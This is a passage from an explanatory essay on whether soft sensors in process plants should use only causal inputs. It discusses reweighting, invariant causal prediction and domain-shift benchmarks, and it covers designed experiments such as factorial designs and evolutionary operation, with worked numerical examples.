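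The selected inputs do not look much like a short list of causes either. In the split that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the direct version kept 358 debutanizer readings and the version with all links kept 105, although direct causes should be the smaller group. The direct version kept all seven variables, so on this dataset it chose only which past readings of each to use. Its inputs included the two bottom temperatures, which Chen and colleagues consider effects of the butane content.

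One experiment gives some support to the causal interpretation. In the reactor, the peaks for coolant flow, jacket temperature and reactor temperature lay at negative delays, which suggested that these variables respond to the concentration. When Chen and colleagues included the variables' most recent readings anyway, the error of the version with all links rose from 0.077 to 0.112. But a variable that responds to the concentration should normally help to predict it while conditions stay the same, so the rise may have more to do with the model having too many inputs and only a few latent variables. Chen and colleagues also describe reactor temperature as critical to the reaction rate. If so, it must affect the concentration as well as respond to it.

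The method missed two causes known from process knowledge to be important, the pressure at the top of the debutanizer and the feed flow into the reactor. Chen and colleagues explain that both hardly varied because the plant kept them within narrow limits. Control had hidden their effects, as it hid a cause in Kennaway's simulation. When somebody later changes the pressure setpoint, the butane content will change for a reason that the soft sensor barely accounts for, and the old test data could not have revealed this problem.

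### Stable-LSTM

Chen and colleagues choose the inputs first and then fit a model. Zhang, Song and colleagues do both in one neural network, Stable-LSTM, in their 2024 article *Bayesian-Based Causal Structure Inference with a Domain Knowledge Prior*. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a time series step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Stable-LSTM uses one to compute features from the plant's measurements. It then learns a hidden causal structure in the process and weights each training sample to reduce the correlations between features.

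Engineers' knowledge enters as a prior, a probability for the structure before the program uses any data. For example, suppose the data are ten times as likely if a particular link exists as if it doesn't. An engineer who gave the link a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 91%, but one who gave it 5% should give it only 34%. A whole network has far too many possible structures for an exact calculation, so Zhang and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of probability distributions for the one closest to the exact answer.

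A prior based on engineers' knowledge can rule out absurd links that a short record happens to support. It also includes the engineers' mistakes, which are hardest to correct where the data vary little.

### How reweighting removes a correlation

An example with 120 invented batches from the small reactor illustrates sample weights. The yield depends only on whether the vessel is hot, which raises it by 6 points. Vent gas has no effect on the yield, but most hot batches have a high gas flow.

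| Vessel | Yield | Batches with high gas | Weight of each | Batches with low gas | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 | 12 | 1.67 | 28 | 0.71 |
| Warm | 0 | 12 | 1.67 | 28 | 0.71 |
| Hot | 6 | 36 | 0.56 | 4 | 5 |

An engineer codes cool, warm and hot as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a linear regression of yield on temperature and gas. A straight line can't follow the jump in yield at the hot end, and high gas happens to indicate a hot vessel, so the gas term compensates for the line's poor fit. The fitted effect of high gas is 1.05 points of yield.

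The weights make every combination count as 20 batches. Temperature and gas are then unrelated, and the weighted regression gives gas a coefficient of exactly 0. On the old record, its mean squared error is slightly higher than that of the ordinary regression, 2.0 compared with 1.79. But if a new supplier's lots always produce high gas, the ordinary regression's error rises to 2.34, while the weighted regression's error stays at 2.0.

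Real inputs are continuous and numerous, so an engineer can't fill in such a table. *Stable Learning for Trustworthy Modeling in Industrial Processes With Small Samples* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution. A program makes a copy of the data, drawing the values in each column at random and independently of the other columns, which removes the correlations between them. It then trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. Each sample's weight is the probability that it came from the copy divided by the probability that it came from the original, so combinations of inputs that would be more common without the correlations count for more.

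*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that, with unlimited data, a linear regression gives a coefficient of zero to inputs with an unstable relationship to the target if the sample weights make all inputs independent. This holds even when the true relationship is nonlinear.

Reweighting effectively shrinks the dataset, which is a problem when data are limited. In the example, four batches carry a sixth of the total weight, and the 120 weighted batches contain about as much information as 70 equally weighted ones. The loss is usually much greater with plant data, because the real causes are also correlated with one another and the method removes those correlations too. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* concludes that two leading versions need enormous samples for this reason. Reweighting cannot work if two inputs always moved together, because there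 are no exceptional batches to give more weight.

Reweighting also solves a narrower problem than its advocates sometimes suggest. In the example, gas got a false coefficient because the regression had the wrong shape. A curve that fitted the jump in yield would have given gas a coefficient of zero without any weights. Nor can reweighting correct for a cause that nobody recorded. In Box's reactor, pressure is the only input, so there is no correlation between inputs to remove. Every weight is therefore 1, and the false slope of −1.2 remains.

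The word "causal" can also mislead here. Cao, Wang and their co-authors call a variable causal if it belongs to the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. It contains the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the small plant, product moisture would therefore count as a causal variable for the yield, although a new dryer setting would make it useless as an input. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not recover the blanket exactly and that it relies on some inputs keeping a stable relationship with the target.

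### Tests with changed operating conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested Stable-LSTM on a three-phase flow facility and on a distillation process for m-phenylenediamine. They report that it estimated the target more accurately than seven existing methods under distribution shift, and that its causal structure agreed best with engineers' knowledge.

The flow facility at Cranfield University sends water, oil and air through pipes and separators. *Dynamic probabilistic predictable feature analysis for multivariate temporal process monitoring* (2021) describes 16 datasets with 24 variables, three from normal operation and 13 with faults. For the normal data, researchers combined four air flow rates with five water flow rates, giving 20 operating conditions. Because the two flows vary independently, an engineer can train a soft sensor on some combinations and test it on others, which makes the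 facility well suited to these tests. *KANS* (2025) used the same facility to test soft sensors, treating six of its physical sensors as targets, one at a time.

A test under distribution shift is closer to what a plant needs than the test by Chen and colleagues. But the full method's higher accuracy doesn't show that the causal structure was responsible, since the prior, the weights and the network could each have helped. The structure's agreement with engineers' knowledge is weaker evidence because the method had already biased the structure towards that knowledge, as with the monitoring graph for the air separation plant.

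Cao and colleagues combined reweighting with artificial samples to make up for scarce data. Their program compresses the real samples into a few dimensions, generates new points in that smaller space, and converts them back into plant measurements. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the combination reduced the average error by 47.8% compared with ordinary regression, but by only 12.5% compared with artificial samples alone, so most of the improvement there did not come from reweighting. On a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, it reduced the error by 41.5% compared with the best competing method that also used artificial samples.

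Artificial samples can fill gaps between real ones, but they are not reliable evidence about a combination of settings that the plant has never run.

### Other methods, tools and a refinery case

In a 2025 review, Cao and colleagues divide ways of finding causes into randomised experiments, computer simulation and analysis of existing records. They consider experiments seldom practical in large plants and note that simulation requires expertise and extensive data. Most soft-sensor researchers therefore analyse existing records with methods such as PC, FCI, the Granger test and relatives of VARLiNGAM.

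The review also lists free software. Tigramite searches for causal links in time series, and the Causal Discovery Toolbox has several algorithms for other data. DoWhy, EconML and CausalML mainly estimate the size of an effect, and engineers using DoWhy start by drawing a causal graph. Much of this software was written for other purposes, such as predicting which customers will respond to an advertisement, so Cao and colleagues advise engineers to adapt it to the plant. They also recommend checking the links it finds whenever the feed or the weather changes.

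Cao and colleagues' own example is a soft sensor for the flash point of diesel, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The data, from the Parkland refinery in Canada, contained over 6,000 samples with 24 inputs. FCI and the Granger test together selected 9 inputs. Cao and colleagues trained a model based on decision trees on the first 4,800 samples, and its accuracy stayed consistent when they tested it on two sets of 600 chosen for their distinctly different operating conditions.

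This is the right kind of test data, but Cao and colleagues give no result for the same model with all 24 inputs, or with 9 inputs chosen by correlation. The model with all 24 inputs might have been just as consistent.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers in this field test their methods on the same few public datasets, mainly the debutanizer, the Tennessee Eastman process and the Cranfield facility. Each new method has to beat published results on these datasets, so some of the progress may come from adapting methods to them.

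Checks against expert opinion are also easy to pass. On the debutanizer, Chen and colleagues explained the strong links by the physics of distillation and the lack of a link from pressure by tight control. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could have reconciled almost any list of links with process knowledge. In a stricter check, engineers would write down the links they expect before the program runs, including those that control should hide.

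The most common evidence is accuracy on later data, which cannot distinguish causes from stable correlations. Box's pressure model, for example, would pass such a test until operators changed their rule. A more informative test would change something that should break the correlations but not the causal relationship, such as the supplier, a controller's tuning or an operating rule. It would then compare the causal inputs with the same number of inputs chosen by correlation, using the same regression and the same range of past readings.

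Developers of soft sensors do not yet rely on causal inputs alone. In *A Novel Automated Soft Sensor Design Tool for Industrial Applications*, Cao, Su and colleagues present software that can extract causal features. They tried it on a catalytic cracking unit at the Parkland refinery. The software also monitors each sensor's accuracy, warns users when performance deteriorates, and periodically retrains the model on new data.

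## Do causal inputs predict better in new conditions?

Soft-sensor researchers rarely test whether models with only causal inputs predict better than models with all available inputs when conditions change, but machine-learning researchers have done so in other fields. In a comparison on 16 tasks, the models with only causal inputs never predicted better. This seems to contradict a well-established theory, but the theory guarantees less than many people assume.

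### What should stay the same

An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as one supplier, one season or one machine. (Machine-learning researchers often call it a domain.) Let S be the set of all direct causes of the target Y. If the mechanism that produces Y does not change, then for any two environments e and f

Pₑ(Y | X_S) = P_f(Y | X_S)

This property is called invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, derive it from the equation Y = g(X_S, ε), where g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of the causes X_S. Everything else may change, including how the causes vary.

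Plants can violate these conditions. An ageing catalyst changes g, while a hidden confounder or a controller that responds to the target makes ε depend on the causes. Leaving out a direct cause can also make the relationship between the target and the remaining causes vary across operating conditions.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this property into a method for finding causes. If only certain sets of inputs have a stable relationship with the target, the direct causes should be among them. A fast version of their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

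1. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, fit one regression to the data from all environments.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same average and the same variance in every environment, and reject the set if they don't.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

If the tests have a 5% error rate and the invariance assumption holds, the reported list contains only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, step 3 removes every input outside it. The method does not assume faithfulness, and the engineer does not need to know which variables changed between environments. However, the number of sets to test doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs require over a million regressions.

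Peters and colleagues allow any split into environments based on something the target does not influence, so an engineer can split the batches by supplier or by month, but not by product quality. Splitting them into good and bad batches would change the distribution of the yield even among batches with identical causal inputs.

The guarantee says nothing about causes that the list omits, and an empty list satisfies it. A small model shows how easily that happens. Let X₁ be a direct cause of Y, such as vessel temperature, and let X₂ be a downstream reading that responds to Y:

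- Y = X₁ + n
- X₂ = Y + m

X₁, n and m are independent, with variances 1, 1 and 0.25. In a second production campaign, the vessel runs one unit hotter on average and nothing else changes. The table shows the test results.

| Inputs | Difference between the campaigns' average residuals | With 1,000 batches per campaign | With 100 batches per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | rejected | rejected |
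| X₁ | 0 | passes | passes |
| X₂ | 0.1 | rejected | usually passes |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 | passes | passes |

With 1,000 batches per campaign, X₁ is in both sets that pass, so the method correctly reports it. With 100, the set containing only X₂ usually passes too, and the list is then empty because the three sets have no input in common. If the campaigns had differed only in the calibration of the downstream sensor, the yield would not have changed, so the empty set would pass and the list would be empty for any number of batches.

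### Sixteen tasks from outside industry

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how useful causal inputs are in practice, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks included predicting diabetes, hospital deaths, income and voting. None came from an industrial plant.

For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs using published studies. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A larger set of "arguably causal" inputs also included those with plausible effects or with influence in both directions. For diabetes, education was classed as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect of the disease. The researchers then trained standard methods, such as decision-tree ensembles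 and neural networks, on each set of inputs. They chose the best models by their accuracy in the original domain and tested them in a new one, such as patients of a different race for the diabetes models.

Models with all inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new domain on all 16 tasks. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strictly causal one on every task. The size of the advantage varied widely. In the plots for diabetes and unemployment, all the accuracies in the new domain are within about one percentage point of each other, including that of a model that always gives the same answer. The range is about two points for hospital deaths and about 20 for income.

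The strictly causal sets were often too small for a fair comparison. For predicting hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classified 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal, and on 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal sets allow a better comparison. On 15 of the 16 tasks, models using these sets lost about as much accuracy when the domain changed as models using all inputs, so the additional inputs seldom made the models more fragile and did not make them more robust.

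Five tasks had inputs that were effects of the target. Used alone, these inputs did no better than a constant prediction in the original domain, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal inputs still improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

Because some inputs may be in the wrong category, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added other inputs one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, broke the pattern. Some models for this task did better in the new domain without the input that records which skill the question tests. That input is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not support the case for causal inputs. The shift in this task is also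 unusually severe. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) reports that the accuracy of one tree-based model fell from 94% to 58%.

Causal discovery algorithms did not select better inputs than the researchers had. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned causes for only one. The PC algorithm returned causes for 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, PC listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause, although it is more plausibly a result. Five methods designed to learn invariant relationships did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs.

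Nastl and Hardt point out that the theory's guarantee concerns the worst case, and they do not claim to have refuted it. If the inputs may change by any amount while the target's mechanism stays fixed, the model based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible maximum error. A model with other inputs may still be more accurate after a mild change. In their simulations, causal inputs predicted better only after a strong shift.

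### Were the causal inputs stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks where they judged that causal inputs had done worst compared with all inputs: income, public health coverage and voting. Using Nastl and Hardt's plots, they found that many non-causal inputs had nearly the same relationship with the target in both domains. Some of the largest changes were in supposedly causal inputs, including birthplace and race in the income task. Under these conditions, a model with all inputs should predict better than one with only causal inputs.

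Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these inputs or lacked data on a confounder. Another possibility is that some other cause of income has a different distribution in the new state. This can change the relationship between income and birthplace, because invariance applies to all the direct causes together. In all three cases, the chosen inputs do not meet the theory's conditions, which is also how Nastl and Hardt interpret their results.

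Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal inputs win. They generated the target from the equation

y = ax + s × bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal input, r a group of inputs they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = −1. If x and r are independent and bᵀr has variance v, the model with only x has an error variance of 1 + v before and after the switch. The error variance of the model with all inputs rises from 1 to 1 + 4v. This shows how harmful an unstable input can be, but the equation is an odd choice for the purpose. As written, r acts on y, so reversing the sign of s changes the target's own mechanism.

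Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of models that use all inputs to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In their simulation, y rises with x within each environment. Between environments, a hidden variable moves the averages of x and y in opposite directions, so a regression on the combined data gives x a negative slope. Adding an input that carries information about the hidden variable makes the predictions more accurate, even if that input has no effect on y. In Box's reactor, a record of the froth would be such an input.

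Later results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The model did better with all variables than with only the causal ones. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph as a loose guide for constructing new inputs from existing ones. In tests that shifted the inputs but not the mechanisms, it lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91 to 95% of its performance on US census data from a different state or a later year, where the mechanisms may have changed. A causal graph may therefore be more useful for guiding a model than for deciding which inputs to exclude.

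### When a downstream reading helps

The small model with X₁ and X₂ can reconcile the theory with these results. As in the earlier soft-sensor example, X₁ alone leaves the error n, with variance 1. With both inputs, the engineer can also use the difference X₂ − X₁ = n + m, which is a noisy reading of n. Since n supplies 1/1.25 of its variance, the best estimate of n is 0.8 times the difference. The prediction is then

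X₁ + 0.8(X₂ − X₁) = 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂

Its error is 0.2n − 0.8m, with a variance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Adding an effect of the target as an input reduces the error variance by four-fifths.

Now suppose that the downstream sensor acquires an offset b. The prediction moves by 0.8b, so its mean squared error becomes

0.2 + 0.64b²

This exceeds 1 when b is greater than about 1.12, which is a little over twice the standard deviation of the sensor's noise. The table compares the two models after several changes.

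| Change | Error with X₁ | Error with X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| X₁ rises by 3 on average | 1 | 0.2 |
| Downstream sensor reads 0.5 too high | 1 | 0.36 |
| Downstream sensor reads 2 too high | 1 | 2.76 |
| Noise variance of the downstream sensor rises sixfold | 1 | 1 |
| Ageing catalyst lowers Y by 2 at every X₁ | 5 | 0.36 |

As the theory predicts, changes to the downstream sensor do not affect the causal model. The last row shows a change that the theory excludes, in which the downstream reading falls with the yield, so using it as an input corrects most of the error. Effects of the target could have helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks for the same reason, if the mechanisms that produced the targets differed between domains.

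Whether to include the downstream reading therefore depends on what is more likely to change. An offset of 2 makes the combined model much worse while it lasts, but the combined model still has the smaller average error if the offset affects fewer than about 31% of batches. An engineer who most wants to avoid rare large errors, perhaps for safety reasons, might prefer the causal model. For most soft sensors, average accuracy probably matters more, and the plant can maintain it by calibrating the downstream instrument regularly.

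The engineer can't always tell from the inputs alone which change has occurred. A downstream sensor that reads 2 too low and a catalyst that lowers the yield by 2 both reduce X₂ − X₁ by 2. The engineer should stop using X₂ if the sensor is wrong, but rely on it if the catalyst has changed. A few laboratory measurements of Y would show which has happened. With a sensor offset of 1.12, where the two models are equally good, the combined model's errors shift by 0.9 on average, twice their usual standard deviation. Four laboratory results should normally be enough to detect this shift.

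### Choosing stable inputs

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, give a general rule for including effects of the target as inputs. They assume that nothing directly changes the target's mechanism. The best set of inputs whose relationship with the target stays stable, which they call the stable blanket, then consists of the target's direct causes, the direct effects that no disturbance reaches, and the other direct causes of those effects. A disturbance counts as reaching an effect if it acts on that effect directly or on another effect of the target upstream of it. If nothing is disturbed, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket, and if every variable except the target is disturbed, it shrinks to the direct causes.

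In the small batch reactor, the stable blanket would include product moisture, and the dryer's settings if the plant records them, as long as the dryer works as before. If the dryer changed in a way the data do not record, both would no longer belong to it. The rule is harder to apply in a plant with many control loops. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) notes that the original theory covers only systems without hidden variables or cycles.

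Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a similar model with two direct causes and two effects. Both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount t, and the other effect keeps its mechanism. The errors in the new environment are

- direct causes only: 1
- direct causes and the steady effect: 1/2
- all four inputs: 1/3 + t²/9

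Using all the inputs is best until t reaches about 1.22, and it still beats using the direct causes alone until t is about 2.45. Invariant causal prediction does badly here because, if the training data come from two environments that differ only in one of the causes, it returns that cause and omits the other. The cause it returns is correct, but the error of a model that uses only that cause grows without limit once the omitted cause shifts.

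Kostin and colleagues suggest training several candidate models on the old data and using a few labelled samples from the new environment to choose among them. In a plant, these samples would be the first laboratory results after a change of supplier. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the candidates' errors, and they prove that no method can choose reliably with far fewer. After a large shift, the candidates' errors differ widely, so a few samples are enough. In their simulations, four samples were too few to eliminate the bad models after a medium-sized shift, and eight worked much better.

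In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) found the same trade-off in a laboratory device they built, a computer-controlled tunnel with an adjustable light source, rotating polarisers and several light sensors. They predicted one sensor's reading from the other variables, then changed parts of the device and tested the predictions again. The model that used only the direct causes, the red, green and blue settings of the light source, was the most stable. Models with more inputs were more accurate under the original conditions but did worse when an intervention affected the additional inputs.

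This setup is closer to a plant than any of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, because the researchers knew the direct causes and the sensors followed known physics. They also disturbed the inputs deliberately, which favours the causal model. The results do not show how often such disturbances occur in production, or that an algorithm could have found the causes. In a companion wind tunnel, PCMCI+ recovered the causal graph about as well as random guessing, even though the data were of the kind it was designed for.

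### Shared and domain-specific mechanisms

When a plant makes several products or runs several machines, some mechanisms may be the same across all of them while others differ. The plant may therefore not have to choose between one model for everything and a separate model for each. *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains* proposes a method for telling the shared mechanisms from those that differ, and tests it on a simulated leak test based on a real manufacturing process.

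The leak test pumps air into a chamber and measures the pressure twice. The temperature X₁ and the air flow X₂ determine the initial pressure X₃, and the pressure after a waiting period, X₄, depends on X₃ and on the unmeasured size of the leak, which enters through a factor H:

- X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + N₃
- X₄ = H × X₃ + N₄

The initial pressure is a direct cause of the final pressure in every product batch, but its effect differs between batches if H does. Suppose an engineer fits a model to a batch with H = 1, where the model's error variance is 1. X₃ has a variance of 3 in the simulation, so the error variance rises to 1 + 0.5² × 3 = 1.75 in a batch with H = 0.5. The model does not transfer between these batches, even though its input is a direct cause. The equation for X₃, however, holds in every batch.

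The method first learns a causal graph from the combined data of all domains, with a small neural network predicting each variable from its causes. It then tests whether each network's residuals are independent of the domain. If they are, it treats that mechanism as shared across domains. Finally, it learns a separate graph for each domain, keeping the shared mechanisms fixed or penalising departures from them.

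The researchers simulated three domains and repeated each experiment 100 times. When H varied, the method wrongly classified the mechanism for X₄ as shared in 5 of the 100 runs with 1,000 samples per domain, in 15 with 100 samples, and in 95 with 10. A manufacturer with a handful of parts from each new product would therefore usually miss the change. With 100 samples, the version that penalised departures recovered more accurate graphs than either combining all the data or treating each domain separately. With 10 or 1,000 samples, it only matched the better of the two.

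Another experiment held the air flow constant within each domain but gave it a different value in each, so only a comparison between domains could reveal its effect. The mechanism for X₃ was the same in every domain, which should have suited the method. With 1,000 samples, however, the method identified that mechanism as shared in only 37 of 100 runs, probably because the neural network had not been trained to convergence. Combining all the data worked better. The simulations also contain no hidden common causes, so they do not test how the method would perform with an impurity like Box's.

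## Checking suspected causes by experiment

An unrecorded common cause, such as Box's impurity, can mislead most methods that rely on routine records. In an experiment, the engineer chooses the setting of the suspected cause, so the impurity no longer influences it. But no plant can experiment on hundreds of variables, so someone has to choose which few to test.

Rotari and Kulahci propose using routine records to choose which inputs to test by experiment. The engineer first fits a predictive model to the existing data and picks out a few important inputs. People who know the process then judge which of these make sense, and the engineer tests those in a randomised experiment. If the model fits poorly, the plant may need new sensors or better records first.

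The model has to produce a short, definite list of suspected causes. It does not have to be causal, because the experiment should rule out the false candidates. Producing such a list is difficult when inputs are correlated, since a variable that merely moves with a cause can look as important as the cause.

### Three settings on a 3D printer

Rotari and Kulahci tried this on an industrial 3D printer that can make hundreds of parts in one batch. The target was tensile strength, the greatest pull the material can withstand before it breaks or deforms. The records covered 18 batches and 53 process variables.

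They first fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and ranked the variables by how much each contributed to its accuracy. The ranking had no obvious cut-off, and correlations between the variables made it unreliable. They then used Conditional Boruta, their own method for correlated inputs. Ordinary Boruta adds dummy variables to the data and keeps a real variable only if it is more important than the dummies.

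Conditional Boruta kept three variables. One relates to how the printer creates each thin layer, another is the temperature at which the layer fuses, and the third is exposure to light, which gradually deteriorates. The process engineers found all three plausible and identified the machine settings that affect them, which the article calls Factors 1, 2 and 3 for confidentiality.

A list drawn from so few batches needs checking. If none of the 53 variables were related to strength, a simple correlation test at the 5% level would still flag two or three of them on average. Light exposure that declines over 18 batches will also correlate with anything else that drifts over the same period.

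The experiment used a low and a high level of each factor and ran all eight combinations once. With the low level coded as −1 and the high level as +1, the fitted model was

strength = 37.80 + 0.503 × Factor 2 + 0.315 × Factor 3

Raising Factor 2 from low to high therefore adds about 1.0 to the strength, or 2.7%, and raising Factor 3 adds about 0.6. The p-values, 0.005 and 0.031, are somewhat too low because Rotari and Kulahci picked out the largest effects and then treated the rest as noise. They call the finding tentative and recommend further runs at middle settings to check for curvature. Factor 1 showed no clear effect, but eight runs were probably too few to detect any effect smaller than about 0.5.

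Two of the three candidates thus appear to be real causes, which is a good result for the shortlist. However, the experiment did not include any setting that the screening had rejected, so it cannot show how many causes the screening missed. It also cannot show whether the engineers would have named the same settings without any data.

### Why randomising a setting works

Suppose an engineer at a reactor like Box's wants to test both temperature and pressure. In this invented example, the yield is

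y = 70 + 2t − 3u

where t is −1 at the low temperature and +1 at the high one, and u is the unmeasured impurity in the lot. Pressure has no effect. The engineer runs each combination of the two settings twice, in random order. Of the eight lots, three have u = 1, two have u = 0 and three have u = −1.

| Temperature | Pressure | Impurity of the two lots | Yields | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
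| Low | Low | 1 and 0 | 65 and 68 | 66.5 |
| High | Low | 1 and −1 | 69 and 75 | 72 |
| Low | High | −1 and 0 | 71 and 68 | 69.5 |
| High | High | 1 and −1 | 69 and 75 | 72 |

The average yield is 72 at the high temperature and 68 at the low one, so the estimated effect of temperature is 4, which is correct. For pressure the averages are 70.75 and 69.25, an apparent effect of 1.5. This difference arose only because the low-pressure batches happened to get slightly more impure lots.

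That error averages zero over all the random orders the engineer could have drawn, and its standard deviation is about 2, so a result of 1.5 is no evidence that pressure matters. The standard deviation falls to about 0.6 with ten times as many batches.

If operators had set the pressure by looking at the froth, the four most impure lots would have run at high pressure. Pressure would then appear to lower the yield by 4.5, and running more batches in the same way would not correct this estimate. Randomisation stops the froth and every other factor, including those nobody has thought of, from influencing the pressure, because a random number determines it.

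However, the operators have to follow the plan. If they still raise the pressure whenever they see froth, froth again influences the pressure. Where safety requires them to intervene, the engineer can compare batches by the pressure the plan assigned rather than the pressure used. This keeps the comparison fair, but it understates the effect of pressure because some batches did not follow the plan.

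Running the batches in random order also protects against drift. If all the low-pressure batches came first, an ageing catalyst would make high pressure look harmful. If one lot is large enough for four batches, the engineer can remove the impurity's influence altogether by running all four combinations on it.

An experiment that includes every combination of levels is called a factorial design. Here, all eight yields contribute to the estimates of both the temperature effect and the pressure effect. Changing one setting at a time would take twelve batches for the same precision: four at the starting point, four with a new temperature and four with a new pressure. It also would not show whether the effect of temperature depends on the pressure.

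The number of combinations doubles with every added setting, so ten settings have 1,024. *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* (Box, 1991), first published some thirty years earlier, recommends running only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations when few settings are likely to matter. The results are then more ambiguous. Four of the eight printer runs would have been enough to estimate the effects of all three factors, but each estimate would have included the joint effect of the other two. If the first fraction leaves several explanations open, the engineer chooses a second one that separates them. Box thought that statisticians put too much emphasis on the single decisive experiment, and that investigators learn by alternating between conjecture and test.

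### Small changes during normal production

The usual experimental designs change settings by enough to disturb production. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) proposed a gentler method for plants that could not accept this disruption. He argued that a process should generate both the product and information on how to improve it. Plant staff would make small planned changes during normal production, which suited an industry short of technical specialists.

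For two settings, a common pattern has five points: the current settings and the four combinations of slightly higher and slightly lower values. The staff run all five once, which makes one cycle, and repeat the cycle until an effect stands out from the noise. They then move the centre of the pattern in the direction that gave better results and start again.

Averaging is what makes such small effects visible. After n cycles, the estimated effect of a setting is the difference between the averages of 2n batches at its higher value and 2n at its lower value. If σ is the standard deviation of the yield between batches at the same settings, the standard error of that difference is

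√(σ²/2n + σ²/2n) = σ/√n

Suppose σ is 1 point of yield and the small change in temperature raises the yield by half a point, which nobody would notice in a single batch. The last column of the table gives the chance that a test at the 5% level, done once at the end, detects the effect.

| Cycles | Batches | Standard error | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 17% |
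| 16 | 80 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 32 | 160 | 0.18 | 81% |

Slow drift does little harm because every cycle contains all five points. Testing after every cycle and stopping at the first significant result is more dangerous, since it will raise false alarms much more often than 5% of the time.

Several people tried to speed the method up, but Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, knew of only one modification that had seen much use, the simplex version. With two settings to adjust, it starts from three points, drops the worst and tries that point's mirror image across the line through the other two. It can change the settings after every batch, but without repetition one unlucky batch can send it in the wrong direction.

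Evolutionary operation never became common outside the chemical industry. The hand calculations were tedious, and many managers did not want to disturb a process that was making acceptable product. The method also handles only two or three settings at a time, and it can miss a much better operating point some distance away.

### Five years of data at BASF Antwerp

Drawing up the shortlist of suspected causes can itself be hard. *Discovering hidden relationships in production data* (Maricau, 2018) describes a continuous process at BASF's Antwerp site. Its yield varied for unknown reasons, and because raw material was expensive, every unwanted by-product cost money. The plant had five years of hourly values from more than 250 sensors.

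The team first removed impossible yields and periods with little or no production, then fitted four kinds of model: stepwise regression, partial least squares, an elastic net (a regression that shrinks its coefficients to cope with correlated inputs) and a random forest. The presentation lists five key variables for each model, 12 different variables in all, and only "Conversion 2" is on all four lists. Process experts could not explain some of the others. None of the models predicted well enough to be used for choosing settings.

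The team then interviewed managers, operators and technology experts, who suggested their own candidates. A regression on these was only about as good as the earlier one. Total production, which the experts had expected to matter most, was less important than they thought.

What helped was a closer look at how the data had arisen:

- Errors in the flow meters made the hourly yield vary by about 1 percentage point, so the team switched to daily averages, which cut this error roughly fivefold.
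- The process took up to 48 hours to settle after a change, and operators often made another change before then. The team kept only days on which the main flows had been stable for at least 48 hours.
- The plant sometimes took in off-specification product of unknown composition, which inflated the calculated yield. The team dropped those days too.

Only 5% of the data remained, or about 90 days out of five years. The stability rule excluded most of the rest. An ordinary regression on the remaining days gave effects that the experts could explain, including one interaction and one curved relationship. The team used the regression to calculate the best settings for a given production load, and added a control room display that shows operators the targets next to the actual values.

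The cleaning corrected a fault in the earlier models, which had paired new settings with yields that still reflected the old ones. It did not remove confounding. If operators chose their settings according to the quality of the raw material, that link would remain in the data from stable days. The experts had helped to choose the candidates, which weakens their approval as evidence. Maricau reports no designed experiment and no figure for the gain in yield. The display would have made a test easy to organise. For example, operators could have followed its targets only in randomly chosen weeks.

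### Small machines with known causes

Even a plant that runs experiments will test only a few links in its causal graph. Gamella and colleagues built their causal chambers so that researchers could test far more. A computer can set 32 of the 41 numerical and categorical variables in the light tunnel. It can also set 21 of the 32 variables in a wind tunnel with two fans, several barometers and an adjustable hatch. The computer can run experiments unattended and take up to millions of readings a day.

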